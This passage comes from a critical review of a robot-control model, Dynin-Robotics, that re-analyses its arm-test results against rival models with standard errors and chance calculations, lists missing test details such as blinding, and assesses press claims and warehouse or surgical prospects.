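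The drop of about 25 points in both video-based models fits the earlier finding that Mimic-Video made little use of instructions on VLABench. But neither model can have ignored the instruction completely if the test covered many colour orders. Four cubes can form 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different stacks. Suppose Cosmos Policy built stable stacks as often as in the unordered task, but in a random order. Its success rate would have been

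67.5% / 24 ≈ 2.8%.

It reached 42.0%, which would mean that about 62% of its stable stacks had the right order. The same calculation gives about 62% for Mimic-Video.

This argument is weaker if the team asked for only a few orders, and the paper doesn't give the number. With two orders, a model that always built the same one could succeed 34% of the time without using the instruction. Replacing the instruction with random text in this task, as the team did on VLABench, would show how much the instruction affected the results.

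The other three models did slightly better when the order was fixed, which is strange. A stack in the right order would also count as a success in the unordered task, so the ordered task should be at least as hard. Chance could explain all three increases if the team made 200 attempts per task. Specifying the order may also make it easier to choose the next cube. If the training recordings contain stacks in many orders, a model given no order has several equally good cubes to reach for and may switch back and forth between them. The training data may also have included more or better recordings of ordered stacks.

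A model can do well at ordered stacking without picturing the finished stack. π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 generate no images when they control a robot, and they succeeded in 64.0% and 63.5% of ordered stacks, not far below the 68.5% for Dynin-Robotics. All three did much better than the two models built on video generators. All three also began with a network that had learned to connect words and images, which may matter more on this task than the ability to picture the outcome.

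### Could chance explain the lead?

Lee and colleagues don't give the number of rollouts or error bars for the arm. The best guess is 200 rollouts per task for each model, unless the team rounded its results to the nearest half point. All twenty scores are multiples of 0.5, and twelve end in .5, which would be impossible with 100 rollouts per task. With 200, each success adds half a point. With 400, about half the scores should fall between multiples of 0.5, but none do.

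Running each of five models 200 times on each of four tasks would require 4,000 rollouts. At two minutes per rollout, including resetting the table, this would take about 133 hours, which is feasible for a university lab.

On this assumption, Dynin-Robotics succeeded 627 times in 800 attempts and π0.5 succeeded 615 times. To judge a difference of 12 successes, one needs to know how much the averages would vary if the team repeated the test. For an average over four tasks with n rollouts each, the standard error is

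SE = ¼ × √(Σ p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the success rate on each task and the sum covers the four tasks. For Dynin-Robotics, the sum of p(1 − p) is

0.975 × 0.025 + 0.855 × 0.145 + 0.620 × 0.380 + 0.685 × 0.315 ≈ 0.600.

With n = 200, this gives a standard error of 1.37 percentage points. For π0.5 the sum is 0.634 and the standard error 1.41 points. The standard error of the difference between them is therefore

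√(1.37² + 1.41²) ≈ 2.0 points.

Dynin-Robotics leads π0.5 by 1.5 points, but two equally good models would end up at least this far apart about 44% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from −2.3 to +5.3 points, so π0.5 could be the better model, or Dynin-Robotics could be ahead by considerably more than 1.5 points.

The last column below shows how the results would change if the team had made only 50 rollouts per task and rounded.

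| Lead of Dynin-Robotics over | Points | Standard error, 200 rollouts | Lead in standard errors, 200 rollouts | Lead in standard errors, 50 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Cosmos Policy | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Mimic-Video | 7.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

With 200 rollouts, Dynin-Robotics's leads over the two NVIDIA models, Cosmos Policy and GR00T N1.6, exceed two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. But making four comparisons increases the probability that at least one shows a large gap by chance. A common correction for this raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 2.5, which the lead over GR00T N1.6 just exceeds and the lead over Cosmos Policy just misses. With 50 rollouts, none of the four leads would reach two standard errors.

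Cosmos Policy scored 26.5 points lower than Dynin-Robotics on ordered stacking. That gap is almost certainly real, since it is about 5.5 standard errors with 200 rollouts and still 2.8 with 50. Cosmos Policy's advantage on the other three tasks is much less certain. Out of 200 attempts at each task, it had one more success at placing fruit, three more at sorting and eleven more at stacking, an average lead of 2.5 points, which is only 1.2 standard errors. GR00T N1.6 did worse than Dynin-Robotics on every task, so the gap between them doesn't depend on the colour order.

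Dynin-Robotics also beat π0.5 on ordered stacking, where Lee and colleagues see its clearest advantage. It succeeded 137 times against 128, a difference of 4.5 points with a standard error of 4.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

It would take many more attempts to tell whether the success rates of Dynin-Robotics and π0.5 differ. If the true difference is 1.5 percentage points, the team would need about 1,370 rollouts per task for each model before the gap equalled two standard errors. Starting both models from the same arrangements of cubes could reduce that number, because a difficult arrangement would affect both. The saving depends on how often the models succeed and fail together. If the results were independent, two models with these success rates would have different outcomes in about 247 of 800 shared arrangements, with one succeeding and the other failing.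 For a difference of 12 successes to equal two standard errors, their outcomes could differ in at most 36 arrangements.

These calculations account only for luck in individual attempts. They leave out luck and skill in training, because the team appears to have tested one trained copy of each model. On VLABench, changing only the number of bins for movements changed Dynin-Robotics's success rate by 17 to 22 points. A similar choice in training π0.5 could change its score by far more than 1.5 points, and the Seoul team knows its own model best. Lee and colleagues are careful to say that they treat numerical differences between models as descriptive.

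### Missing details of the arm test

Several facts about the arm test would change how much it shows:

- The procedure for choosing movements. On VLABench, the choice of procedure changed success on reworded instructions by up to 9.5 points.
- An action-only run. Another 200 ordered stacks without any pictures would be a direct test of the goal image on a real robot. It could reveal a difference of about 9 points or more, which is two standard errors at this success rate.
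- The training recordings. The paper doesn't give the number of demonstrations per task, and doesn't confirm that all five models learned from the same ones for a comparable time. Cosmos Policy might have done badly on ordered stacking because it needed more examples.
- The starting positions. Placing fruit 97.5% of the time is much more impressive if the fruit lay in new places than if it lay where it had been in the demonstrations.
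- The order of the tests. If the team tested one model on Monday and another on Friday, a nudged camera or different light could have affected only one of them. LIBERO-Plus shows how much such changes can matter.

The team also doesn't mention blinding. A person who knows which model is running may unintentionally place the cubes a little more conveniently for it, or wait a moment longer before judging that a wobbling tower has fallen. Software could prevent most of this bias by picking the model at random for each attempt and hiding its name until someone has recorded the result. Random picking would also spread changes in lighting and camera position evenly over the five models.

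The results would be even more convincing if another lab repeated them. Lee and colleagues say the pretrained network has been released, which gives others a starting point. To repeat the arm test exactly, another lab would also need the five post-trained networks and a matching workspace. Training new copies from new demonstrations would take longer, but it would be more useful because it would test whether the method works as well when somebody else uses it.

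### Newer and stronger rivals

The four rivals tested on the arm were not the strongest available in every respect. ABot-M0 did better than Dynin-Robotics on LIBERO and clearly better on LIBERO-Plus, but the team didn't test it on the arm. Physical Intelligence has also moved on from π0.5 to π0.7, so Dynin-Robotics's narrow lead over π0.5 gives no reason to expect a lead over the newer model.

Other developers are using far more data. *'인간 경험 170년치 학습' 똑똑한 로봇 화제* (이, 2026), a ZDNet Korea news article, describes DYNA-2, a model that the American startup Dyna Robotics trained on more than a million hours of video of people at work. The startup has no connection with Dynin-Robotics. At ten steps a second, the 65 million time steps in the Seoul team's pretraining data would last about 1,800 hours, several hundred times less, but unlike video of people, they include the robots' movements.

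The article gives a success rate of 90% for DYNA-2. This can't be compared with the 78.4% for Dynin-Robotics, because the tasks were different. The success rate of Dynin-Robotics ranged from 62.0% to 97.5% across its four tasks.

### Press accounts and the team's plans

WATTBA correctly reports the main result from the team's table, giving 78.4% for Dynin-Robotics and between 73% and 77% for models from NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence. It describes the lead cautiously, saying that the robot succeeded slightly more often than well-known competitors did.

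The article doesn't mention uncertainty and leaves out the results for individual tasks, so its readers don't learn that one of the NVIDIA models did better on three of the four. The robot sometimes failed at each of the four tasks, but the article's opening describes success in almost eight out of ten tasks, which could suggest that the robot mastered most of a long list of jobs.

WATTBA's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that picturing the world and controlling the arm strengthen each other. The conclusion is based partly on the VLABench comparison of training mixes, which doesn't separate better movements from better pictures.

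According to the same article, the researchers next want to test the model with more objects, tasks and environments, then look at warehouses and factories, and in the longer term at robots that assist surgeons. The AIDAS Lab's website also emphasises medical and industrial uses. The paper lists more modest next steps, such as predicting further ahead, measuring the accuracy of the written descriptions, and trying other robots and sensors.

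Warehouses are a reasonable first target. According to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots can do in 2026, autonomous robots already carry goods around warehouses. But they are not yet used commercially for most industrial and household tasks, and a robot that does a task well in a demonstration may be unreliable in practice.

The arm's results give some idea of the distance still to cover. Placing fruit is the task most like picking goods for an order, and Dynin-Robotics succeeded at it 97.5% of the time. If a customer's order has ten items and each pick succeeds independently at that rate, the chance of completing the order without a mistake is

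0.975¹⁰ ≈ 78%.

A person or another system would have to correct roughly one order in five. At the 85.5% success rate for sorting cubes, about 21% of ten-item orders would be completed without a mistake. A warehouse would also have several workstations, with cameras and arms in slightly different positions, and these two kinds of change lowered Dynin-Robotics' performance most on LIBERO-Plus. Post-training on recordings from each workstation might solve this, but someone would have to collect them.

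Surgery is much further away. The AIDAS Lab describes Dynin-Robotics as combining sensors with movement generation, but has so far reported results only with colour cameras. An image can show where an instrument is but little about how hard it is pressing on tissue, so surgical use would probably first require adding the force and touch sensors that the design allows for.
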